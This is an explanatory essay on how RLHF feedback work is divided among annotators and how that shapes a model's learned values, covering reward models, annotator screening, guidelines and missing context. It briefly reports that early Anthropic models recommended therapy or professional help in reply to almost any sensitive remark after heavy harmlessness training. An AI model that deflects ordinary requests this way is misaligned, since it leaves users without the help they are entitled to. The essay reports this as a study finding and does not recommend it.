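# How splitting feedback work among annotators distorts the values a model learns

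## How human feedback is collected, divided up and turned into a training signal

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that after this first stage, the model tends to reproduce the patterns in its text, including harmful and biased ones. Developers therefore train it further to make it a good assistant, partly by having people read its answers and mark which ones are better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

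Most annotators, the people who do the marking, find the work through outside vendors. They usually receive microtasks, which are short, self-contained pieces of work they can finish without seeing the larger project. Many such tasks together shape part of what users later experience as a model's values, such as how readily it refuses a request or how it balances tact against bluntness. Each step between the annotator's screen and the finished model can alter the annotator's judgement, and how a firm divides the work determines much of what is lost.

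### From a prompt to a score

The process starts with a prompt, such as a request for help with a letter to a landlord. The model writes two answers, and an annotator reads both and picks the better one. This choice is called a comparison. Josh Dzieza's investigation *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), published jointly by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a woman in Texas, called Anna in the article, who did this all day with Google DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Each time she typed a message, she chose between two replies. Her instructions were to consider accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness and several other criteria. Often both replies were bad and she had to choose anyway.

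Annotators cannot judge every answer that a model produces while it trains, so the developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about this stage, Chalkidis (2025) found the same two-step procedure in the early work behind OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

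Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for reward models. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If r_A and r_B are the logarithms of those strengths, the rule becomes:

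P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.4 and B a score of 1.4. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 7.4 and 6.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from the recorded choices, adjusting the reward model's settings to make those choices as probable as possible. In the example, an annotator who picked A would cause a small correction, because the formula already made A the more likely choice, while an annotator who picked B would cause a larger one. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 73 picked A, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be almost exactly 1. Both inputs to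 the formula describe answers, and no term represents the annotator.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself to make the chosen answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. DPO normally keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the scores are implicit in the language model's probabilities.

Comparisons no longer supply the whole training signal. Where software can check a result, as when a program passes or fails its tests, the developer can reward the model for passing without using an annotator, though *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this requires a task with a clear right answer. For everything else, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant kinds of supervision, human comparisons and rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. An AI grader can apply a rubric to any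 number of answers. Software can generate rubrics too, but Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for strict criteria of good work in their fields. So human judgement still enters directly where quality is a matter of tone, taste or expert opinion, and indirectly through the standards that AI graders apply. Its share of the training signal is hard to establish from outside. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF but not very open about the process. Many people still do this work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, put OpenAI's contractors in the thousands and reported that several had been fired for using a chatbot to do the job.

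### How the work is divided

The work is most visibly divided among people. Anna shared a chat channel with 1,500 others on the same project. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model, more than any single person or office could have produced. Many pairs are judged by only one annotator. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into one.

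When two or more people judge the same item, the developer can measure inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often they give the same label. The raw percentage overstates agreement, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two annotators who agree on 75% of pairs, where chance predicts 50%, get a kappa of 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also handles larger groups, missing labels and graded scales. Neither measure can show why people differ. Dzieza reports that on an early OpenAI project about summarising text, the researchers themselves agreed only 60% of the time on whether a summary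 was good, even though they knew exactly what the project was for. Xu and colleagues argue that low agreement does not prove the data are bad, since it may come from real differences of view as well as from carelessness.

Firms also divide the work by prompt, and an annotator's decision on one has no formal connection with the next. The splitting can continue after the annotator has finished. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. It then split each ranking into pairs, so 4 answers gave 6 comparisons and 9 gave 36, and discarded ties. Anthropic, which used pairs from the outset, recorded how strongly annotators preferred one answer, discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Meta kept more of this information by training the Llama 2 reward model to put a wider gap between two answers' scores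 when the annotator had marked a stronger preference.

Developers can also split judgements by criterion. Anthropic and Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and for safety in separate projects. Meta did this so that it could give annotators more specific guidance for each. In Anthropic's harmlessness project, annotators tried to provoke bad replies and then picked the more harmful of two. OpenAI had its annotators give each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for faults such as violent content, but Chalkidis found no mention of the scores or boxes being used to train the reward model.

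Annotators also differ in how far removed they are from the user who wrote the prompt. In some projects, Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had sent in. A woman whom Dzieza's 2026 article calls Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, on matters such as whether the tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, but she had to guess this from the text.

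### Working without knowing the purpose

Finally, annotators are separated from the purpose of the project, and the best evidence for this is reporting. For the 2023 investigation, Dzieza spoke to more than two dozen annotators around the world and signed up for the work himself. Projects had names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. Recruits in Nairobi worked alone at home and were ordered to tell nobody what they were working on, though they rarely knew themselves. Most knew their employer only as a website, Remotasks, and did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large data vendor with OpenAI among its customers. Anna knew her project as Dolphin and found out later that it was Sparrow. Several annotators learned whom they were working for by asking the chatbot.

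These interviews are not a representative sample, and much of the work they describe was labelling images, where not knowing the client may do little harm. But the same pattern appears in newer, better-paid work. Katya's first project at Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, had several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took hours, too long to call microwork, and other workers later reviewed the results. Her managers still referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for.

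Research on the people who set the tasks supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies to argue that crowdsourcing platforms are cheap and fast because they give workers minimal context and little or no training. Its own interviews, with 23 task designers, were about whether to warn annotators about distressing material. The designers had no shared standard, and many believed that telling annotators more might lower data quality. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 52 people who had posted data tasks on such platforms. These clients often had untested ideas about who their annotators were, and used improvised qualification tests to sort good annotators from bad. Annotators, who know the data best, had few ways to report a problem with it. Neither paper studied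 chatbot comparisons in particular, and vendors such as Scale AI screen and train annotators more than open platforms do. But in chatbot comparisons too, the task designer decides what annotators are told and has reasons to keep it short.

### Why firms divide it

Cost is the most obvious reason. In 2023, a basic comparison sold for about $1, according to Dzieza's industry sources, while an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports. At these rates, every minute an annotator spends on background is expensive.

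Speed matters almost as much, because engineers want their data before a launch date and demand may jump from a few hundred annotators to thousands and back again. Newcomers can start the same day if a task needs no long introduction. Katya's second offer from Mercor arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed.

Secrecy is another reason to divide the work. Annotation tasks can reveal what a developer is building, and leaks are hard to prevent when so many people are involved. Clients therefore insist on confidentiality, and Dzieza counts the extreme division of labour among the things that protect it, because annotators do not know enough to reveal much. Non-disclosure agreements serve the same purpose for the highly paid contractors in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). It is harder to say whether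 firms make tasks small to keep secrets, or do so to save money and find the secrecy convenient.

The strongest technical reason for dividing feedback work into narrow tasks is consistency. A model learns badly from contradictory labels, and strangers are more likely to agree when they do a narrow task under fixed written rules. Settling disagreements through discussion is slower. DeepMind's researchers met every week to re-rate some of the Sparrow data and debate ambiguous cases, which is feasible for a small team but not for 1,500 people. But annotators can be consistent and wrong. Google once had workers in India sort Reddit posts by emotion without seeing the surrounding context. When the data vendor Surge AI had staff who knew American internet culture redo the job, they judged 30% of the labels mistaken, including one that classed "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Surge sells better-informed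 annotation and so had an incentive to find errors, which is a reason to treat the 30% figure with some caution, though that example is hard to dispute.

### What developers disclose about annotators

Finding out whose judgements went into a model depends on what its developer chooses to publish. Chalkidis went through the public documents for six model families from five companies: GPT, Claude, Llama, Google's Gemini and Gemma, and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers to ten questions, including how the company hired and prepared its annotators, and graded what he found from 0 to 4.

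The informative documents about annotators are early ones. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had used 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It found them through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, and selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. Anthropic's annotators that year were all in the United States, and 68% were white. The company did not filter them by agreement. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 report describes testing annotators on reading, writing and handling sensitive topics, though possibly only those who wrote example answers. It gives no headcount or demographics.

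After that, companies disclosed very little about their annotators. OpenAI published nothing further with GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic stated that it works with data platforms that engage and manage the workers. Google offered general assurances about good practice for Gemini, and Chalkidis found no information on how annotators for Gemma or Qwen were chosen. Xu and colleagues, citing his survey, date the lack of disclosure from the end of 2022, but he counts Llama 2 among the better-documented projects, which would put the start some months later. He suggests several causes besides commercial secrecy, including a shift of attention to new capabilities and the growing use of AI-generated feedback. Because he relied on documents, current to September 2025, he could establish what companies wrote but not what they did. Journalists were reporting large-scale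 outsourcing of this work throughout the same years.

Outsiders know the most about a few dozen annotators who worked on models now long out of use, and about the instructions those annotators were given. OpenAI released the full guidelines for InstructGPT, Anthropic released excerpts and screenshots from an early project, and Chalkidis found no other developer in the survey that had shared its actual guidelines.

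## What annotators are told to do, and how much is left to them

Guidelines settle only some of an annotator's decisions. In its guidelines for evaluating InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator who finds a crude joke in an answer still has to decide whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm, her community's or her own. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make this clear, although the choice should affect whom they hire and how they use the labels.

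### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne calls the first role "extension." A developer that wants its chatbot to sound cheerful cannot read every answer, so it pays annotators to judge as it would. If the developer thinks an annotator misjudged an answer, it has no reason to defer to her.

In the second role, annotators provide evidence. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dosage gives the developer evidence about a fact. Someone who reports that quoting a rude song lyric would offend people gives evidence about a community's views. The developer may still disagree, but ignoring what the annotators know would be irrational.

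The third role is authority, where a judgement counts because of who made it. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public should decide whether the chatbot may refuse to state it. A lone annotator doesn't have the authority to decide this. For a group of annotators to have it, they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decision.

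| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels; measure agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
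| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both agreement scores and designers' labels | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both agreement scores and designers' labels | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

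Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call an answer offensive. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, the other 40 have probably misjudged what the designers would say. If their job is to report a community's views, the 60–40 split is the finding, and a developer that records only "offensive" loses most of that information. If the annotators hold authority, 60 votes may settle the matter, though the developer might still owe the minority some protection.

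Coyne argues that some combinations of roles are self-defeating. For example, a developer cannot hire people for agreeing with it and then present their labels as the public's view. He warns that a company could use such a claim to shift responsibility for a model's behaviour onto others while keeping control of it. The authority role would be particularly hard to claim today, because leading developers have largely stopped publishing who their annotators are. Coyne also suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, since each may be playing a different role. This is plausible, but he offers no experimental evidence and calls for research on how the wording of instructions changes the way annotators approach a task.

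### OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's intuitions

Two projects from 2022 took nearly opposite approaches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each InstructGPT task and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne quotes this as a clear case of extension, but it is the second item in a list of influences, after the annotators' own preferences and before those of the customers who wrote the prompts. Extension therefore describes what OpenAI tried to control better than it describes everything that influenced the data.

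Under the guidelines for the final evaluations, annotators were to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

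For the training data, however, OpenAI had told annotators to put helpfulness first, so the order of these values came from the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse harmful requests raised design questions they had not yet resolved, and they say that perhaps the resulting model's greatest limitation is how readily it follows harmful instructions. They also suspected that the model hedged on simple questions partly because annotators were told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, but they did not test this by changing the instruction and retraining.

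Anthropic's researchers took a looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that diverse data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne classes this approach as evidence because the researchers valued annotators' independent input.

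Only about 20 people were producing roughly 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep working with. The researchers based their choice on the quality and variety of people's conversations with the model, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges. This avoids selecting directly for agreement, but it still favours people who write well.

Anthropic also gave its annotators some guidance. It told them that lying is not helpful, that the assistant should always be polite, and that it should refuse highly inappropriate requests. Longer instructions included worked examples, one of which showed several possible replies to someone introducing a new dog to a cat. The best reply gave correct advice and suggested a vet or trainer if problems continued. The researchers also wrote to their regular annotators every day on the messaging service Slack and discussed difficult cases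 with them. Coyne thinks this contact diluted the annotators' independent judgement, but concedes that it may have been necessary.

Even with a loose definition of harm, the form of the question affected what the model learned. Anthropic's annotators marked the more harmful reply, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but very little about how to reply well to a harmful request. Some early models recommended therapy or professional help in response to almost any sensitive remark. Bai and colleagues attribute this to training too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and think their way of collecting the data made it difficult for models to learn anything subtler than refusal.

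### How screening for agreement selects values

OpenAI also used its researchers' judgements to decide who could become an annotator. It measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and about how to rank answers. The researchers also graded, on a scale of 1 to 7, the replies applicants wrote to delicate prompts. Because the law prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and a 6 for the written replies.

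A test like this cannot distinguish a careless applicant from a careful one with different values. Suppose that a fifth of the items depend on whether a tactful answer is better than a blunt one, and that the researchers prefer tact. An applicant who also prefers tact and makes a few mistakes matches them on 85% of all items. An equally careful applicant who prefers bluntness matches them on only 15% of the tact items and 85% of the rest, for a total of 71%. If the cutoff is 75%, she fails, while a less careful applicant who prefers tact passes with 76%. If only a tenth of the items had involved tact, the applicant who prefers bluntness would have scored 78% and passed.

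The test items used to screen annotators partly determine which values remain in the pool. Later agreement scores cannot reveal the loss, because the people who would have disagreed have been screened out. The reward model then learns from comparisons in which almost everyone prefers tact, and that strong preference appears to apply to answers in general.

The effect of screening annotators is harder to judge for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors, but did not screen them or use their labels for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened annotators did. Its members also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%, so the screening did not produce an unusually uniform group.

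This is somewhat reassuring about everyday requests. But InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different values could agree on which was better. Few of the prompts raised contested questions. OpenAI's annotators marked 7.7% of those in the reward model's training set as asking for opinions and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement, so even a large difference between the two groups on such prompts would hardly have changed the average.

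At Anthropic, screening annotators by agreement would also have counted against those who supplied difficult cases. Its annotators agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. With chance at 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26, so OpenAI's cutoff would presumably have excluded many of them. When Anthropic had annotators review one another's conversations, those who more often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between replies became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated.

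Agreement screening is still useful when a developer wants annotators to follow its intentions. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as a way to address mismatches between researchers and annotators, and adds that researchers may promote the best performers, for example those with high agreement, to "super raters". This makes sense when annotators are applying a house style, but on disputed moral questions it gives the most influence to the people who least often disagree with the researchers.

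### Leaked guidelines and contested topics

Some of the more recent evidence about instructions comes from leaks. In September 2025, POLITICO reported on documents from an Apple subcontractor in Barcelona. MobileSyrup (2025) describes two versions of the guidelines for judging answers from Apple's AI system, Apple Intelligence. One dated from 2024, and the other appeared shortly after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

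According to 9to5Mac's summary of the report, the 2024 list of sensitive topics already included gun control, LGBTQ+ rights and disputed territories in general. The March 2025 version added elections, vaccines, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan, and policies on diversity, equity and inclusion. It removed the sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It also gave annotators more detail about questions involving Trump, but the instructions on how the model should behave towards him did not change.

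Apple said claims that it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false". In a statement reproduced by AppleInsider, it said it regularly updates the topics outside vendors use to evaluate its models. TransPerfect, the subcontractor, said guidelines can change up to 70 times a year. AppleInsider considers the political reading of the leak unfair, and routine revision could explain at least the new topics. Apple's statement also refers to evaluation, so the leak does not establish that these particular judgements went directly into training.

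Whoever writes such a list decides for every annotator which subjects need special care. Whether a vaccine works, for example, is a question of fact, and Coyne's scheme would call for annotators with medical knowledge. Extra care with vaccines could mean insisting on accuracy or insisting on balance between opposing views, and those two instructions would reward different answers. The instructions also change often, and if a developer pools comparisons from before and after a change, its reward model is trained as if they all answered the same question.

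Rating criteria can also leave annotators no way to record an objection. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) summarises a report by the news site 404 Media on leaked instructions for Microsoft's chatbot. Annotators saw a user's photograph, the requested change and two edited versions, and picked the better edit. They considered whether each edit followed the request, preserved everything else and had visible flaws, as well as its overall quality. Many of the requests were sexual, and annotators discussed users' attempts to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts. None of the four reported criteria covers whether Copilot should have made the edit at all. Microsoft may handle that question elsewhere, but under these criteria an annotator disgusted by a request could record the same choice as one who didn't mind it.

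### Measuring the room for judgement

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much latitude annotators have and how they use it. They compare annotators to judges, who must also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. Unlike judges, annotators give no reasons, and no higher court reviews their decisions.

The researchers used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that involved the public in writing a chatbot's principles. The list includes being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, protecting free speech, obeying the user and not appearing to give official professional advice. They applied these principles to test data from two publicly available safety datasets. The test data from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data described above, has 2,354 pairs of answers, and that from PKU-SafeRLHF,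 from a group at Peking University, has 16,422.

For each pair and each principle, they asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o which answer fitted the principle better, and allowed it to choose neither. They asked with the answers in both orders, to catch verdicts that depended on which came first. This happened in 0.7% of cases for HH-RLHF and 3% for PKU-SafeRLHF, and they excluded those cases. Each pair then fell into one of three groups:

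- Consensus: at least one principle favours one answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

If a user complains of a headache, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. When principles conflict like this, someone has to decide which matters more. Buyl and colleagues found such conflicts in about 15 to 20% of pairs of replies. The rest were cases of consensus, where the principles leave the annotator nothing to decide, or indifference, where they give her no guidance.

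Yet the human labels went against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Random choices would have done so half the time. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare current alignment practice to a kangaroo court.

That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. Anthropic had asked its annotators which reply was more harmful, but the 21 principles were not the annotators' own, and several have little to do with harm. A single principle is also enough to create a consensus if the others are neutral. In one HH-RLHF example, a user says that having rich and poor people is just how America works. One reply distinguishes inequality of wealth from inequality of opportunity, and the other is a question to the user. The annotator chose the first, and GPT-4o rated it better on five principles. But GPT-4o rated the question better at avoiding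 professional advice, though neither reply resembles professional advice in any ordinary sense. If the other five verdicts had been neutral, this one would have made the annotator's reasonable choice count as arbitrary.

Using GPT-4o as the judge is also a problem, because its own verdicts defined the consensus. When it chose between the answers without seeing the principles, it went against that consensus less than 1% of the time. Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, did so in 9.3% and 15.6% of HH-RLHF cases. Part of the human figure may therefore reflect disagreement with GPT-4o, as Buyl and colleagues partly acknowledge in their discussion of limitations.

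Mistakes probably account for another part. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the HH-RLHF labels went against the consensus in about 22 to 23% of cases, less often than the labels themselves. This would make sense if some of the annotators' departures were scattered errors that training averaged out. The reward models' remaining departures could reflect a consistent difference in values, or the models' own mistakes. The 28.9% figure measures how often the labels depart from GPT-4o's reading of someone else's principles, and an outsider can't tell from the label alone which departures were errors.

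Cases where principles conflict are more informative because the labels show which principles tended to win. In HH-RLHF, annotators sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as expected in a task about identifying harm. No principle won every time. The researchers used these results to rank the principles, treating them as competitors in the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

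The reward models reproduced the annotators' ranking fairly well, with a mismatch of 14 to 21% on HH-RLHF, where 0 means an identical order and 100% a complete reversal. Two small language models trained with those reward models did much worse, at 44% and 71%, and their mismatches had been almost as high before training. One of them also disagreed with the consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. This suggests that asking a small model to pick the better answer may be a poor way to measure its values.

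### What detailed rules gain and cost

Detailed rules should make annotators more consistent, and the difference between the two datasets fits that expectation. The annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF checked every answer against 19 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it fell into none of them. Their labels went against the consensus half as often as those in HH-RLHF, where annotators relied mainly on their own sense of harm. But the two projects had different people judging different answers, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. A better test would give the same pairs of answers to two similar groups and vary only the instructions.

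Rules cannot remove all discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that narrower principles conflict less often but also leave more cases that no principle covers. Adding principles to fill those gaps creates new conflicts.

More consistent labels are also not necessarily better evidence. If 100 annotators apply one author's rule about how to discuss Taiwan, their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but it is no better evidence that the rule is right than the author's opinion was. This matters little for house style or for rules based on established medical facts. On contested questions, the developer has paid 100 people to repeat one view and may mistake the result for broad support.

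There are still good reasons to prefer written rules. Coyne notes that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, which has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks to people. Outsiders can also criticise a published rule, but they cannot question an annotator's private reasons. Leaving annotators free does not make their labels representative either, and nobody chose Anthropic's 20 most prolific annotators to represent the public. For disputed values, the case for discretion depends on recruiting a broader group and recording their disagreements.

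Anthropic soon moved much of the judgement about harm from annotators to a written list of principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers collected human comparisons for helpfulness only and used an AI model's feedback for harmlessness. The designers chose the principles, and the AI model compared answers against them. This made the standards easier to inspect, but conflicts between them still had to be settled. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model used one principle at a time. When two principles favoured different answers, the result could depend on which one the model was using.

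## Judging an answer without knowing who asked or why

However detailed the guidelines are, an annotator can judge an answer only by what is on the screen, usually the prompt and any earlier messages in the conversation. She doesn't see who wrote the prompt, what that person already knew, why they asked, or what happened after they acted on the answer.

### One question from two people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a child can have. Answer A gives the dose per kilogram of body weight, the daily maximum and the adjustment for liver disease. Answer B tells the reader to check the strength printed on the bottle, warns that some cold remedies contain the same drug, and explains when to call a doctor. A nurse on a children's ward would want A, but a parent would be safer with B because an arithmetic mistake could cause an overdose.

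In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) mention a similar case, a medical question that might come from a doctor or a layperson. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Many comparisons, perhaps most, require annotators to make judgements that are not basic in this sense. HealthBench, a medical test for chatbots described in *Medmarks* (2026), treats matching an answer to the user's expertise as a separate skill.

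An annotator who doesn't know who asked has to imagine someone. Suppose answer A suits a nurse and answer B suits a parent. If 30 of 100 annotators picture a nurse, 70 picture a parent, and 90% of each group pick the answer that suits the person they have in mind, A gets 27 votes from the first group and 7 from the second, or 34 in all. In the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these votes, B is ahead by 0.66. If everyone had pictured the same person, the lead would have been 2.2, in favor of A for a nurse or B for a parent.

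The reward model therefore learns a mild preference for B that neither the nurse nor the parent has, and training pushes the language model towards B whoever is asking. If the annotators had split evenly, both answers would have received the same score, as if the choice didn't matter. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything like this that influences a label but never reaches the reward model.

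Annotators can look for clues in the wording, but it is hard to understand a stranger from text alone. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own accounts of their emotions with outside readers' labels of the same texts, and found significant limitations in the readers' labels. Readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Guessing someone's profession or purpose is a different task, but it relies on the same limited evidence.

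### Giving annotators the missing context

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when judges have more context. The study used 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o classed 76% of them as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one class. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts needed more context. The researchers then had the models invent that context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure.

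Annotators compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions: no context, context for the annotators only, and context for both the annotators and the models. Three annotators judged the answers to each of 100 prompts for every pair and condition, making 2,700 judgements in total.

Context raised agreement modestly. The researchers measured agreement as the share of annotators who sided with the majority, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Without context, agreement was 66 to 71%. Giving the annotators context added 3 to 5 percentage points, and giving it to the models as well added 3 to 9. Only the 9-point increase was statistically significant. Part of the gain may also come from the procedure, because annotators with context had to check both answers against every follow-up before choosing. Language models acting as judges gained 3 to 11 points, and all of these gains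 were significant.

The table gives the share of prompts that each model won with human judges. The remainder were ties.

| Models | No context | Context for annotators | Context for annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

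The winner changed in two of the three pairs, but only when both the judges and the competing models had the context, so the change partly reflects how well each model used it. Gemini's original lead was also just 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance. When the judges were language models, giving the context only to the judges changed the leader in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost tied.

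For human annotators, this is weaker evidence than the paper's emphasis on flipped rankings suggests. But the total can stay stable even when many individual judgments reverse, since context may shift some comparisons towards each model. Context does seem to have affected how people judged. Ties between Claude and Llama rose from 4% to 18% once annotators had it. Judges with context also cited style, tone or length less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

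Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers changes with the context. In one, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while the one about sales is better for a student entering a business competition. Without context, every model they tested picked the better answer about 50% of the time. With a description of the situation, existing models scored 63 to 81%, and a small reward model the researchers trained on such examples scored 96%.

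The 50% follows from how they built the data, so it doesn't measure how often real preferences reverse. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, adding a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the answers improved accuracy by only 1 to 8 points. Some of those guesses were presumably wrong, so the true context might have helped more.

A short piece of algebra in the same paper explains why a wrong guess is so costly. Let Δ be the true gap between two answers' scores and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. If c is the true context and ĉ the one the reward model assumes, then:

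|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

A reward model's total error is at most its error in the right context plus the change in its estimate from using the wrong one. A model that predicts the preferences of nurses and parents exactly has no error in the right context. But if it scores the nurse's question as a parent's, it puts B ahead by 2.2 when A should be ahead by 2.2, an error of 4.4. Collecting more comparisons from annotators who also have to guess the context would not correct this.

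Recording the context helps only if the reward model uses it. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to reward bad answers, one version of Llama 3 still favoured the originally preferred answer 86.5% of the time on one dataset. *RMGAP* (2026) later tested models on prompts that spelled out the style the user wanted, and six of them averaged only 63 to 70%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) showed a small model a user's past choices and told it to follow them, but the instruction did not consistently help.

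### When the assistant lacks the context too

It may still be fair to judge an answer without knowing who asked, because a general assistant often has no more information about the user than the annotator does. If the painkiller question arrives with no history, the model can't distinguish a nurse from a parent either. Anthropic suggests that its model Claude treat the choice of response as a policy, by imagining everyone who might plausibly have sent the message and asking what response would be best overall.

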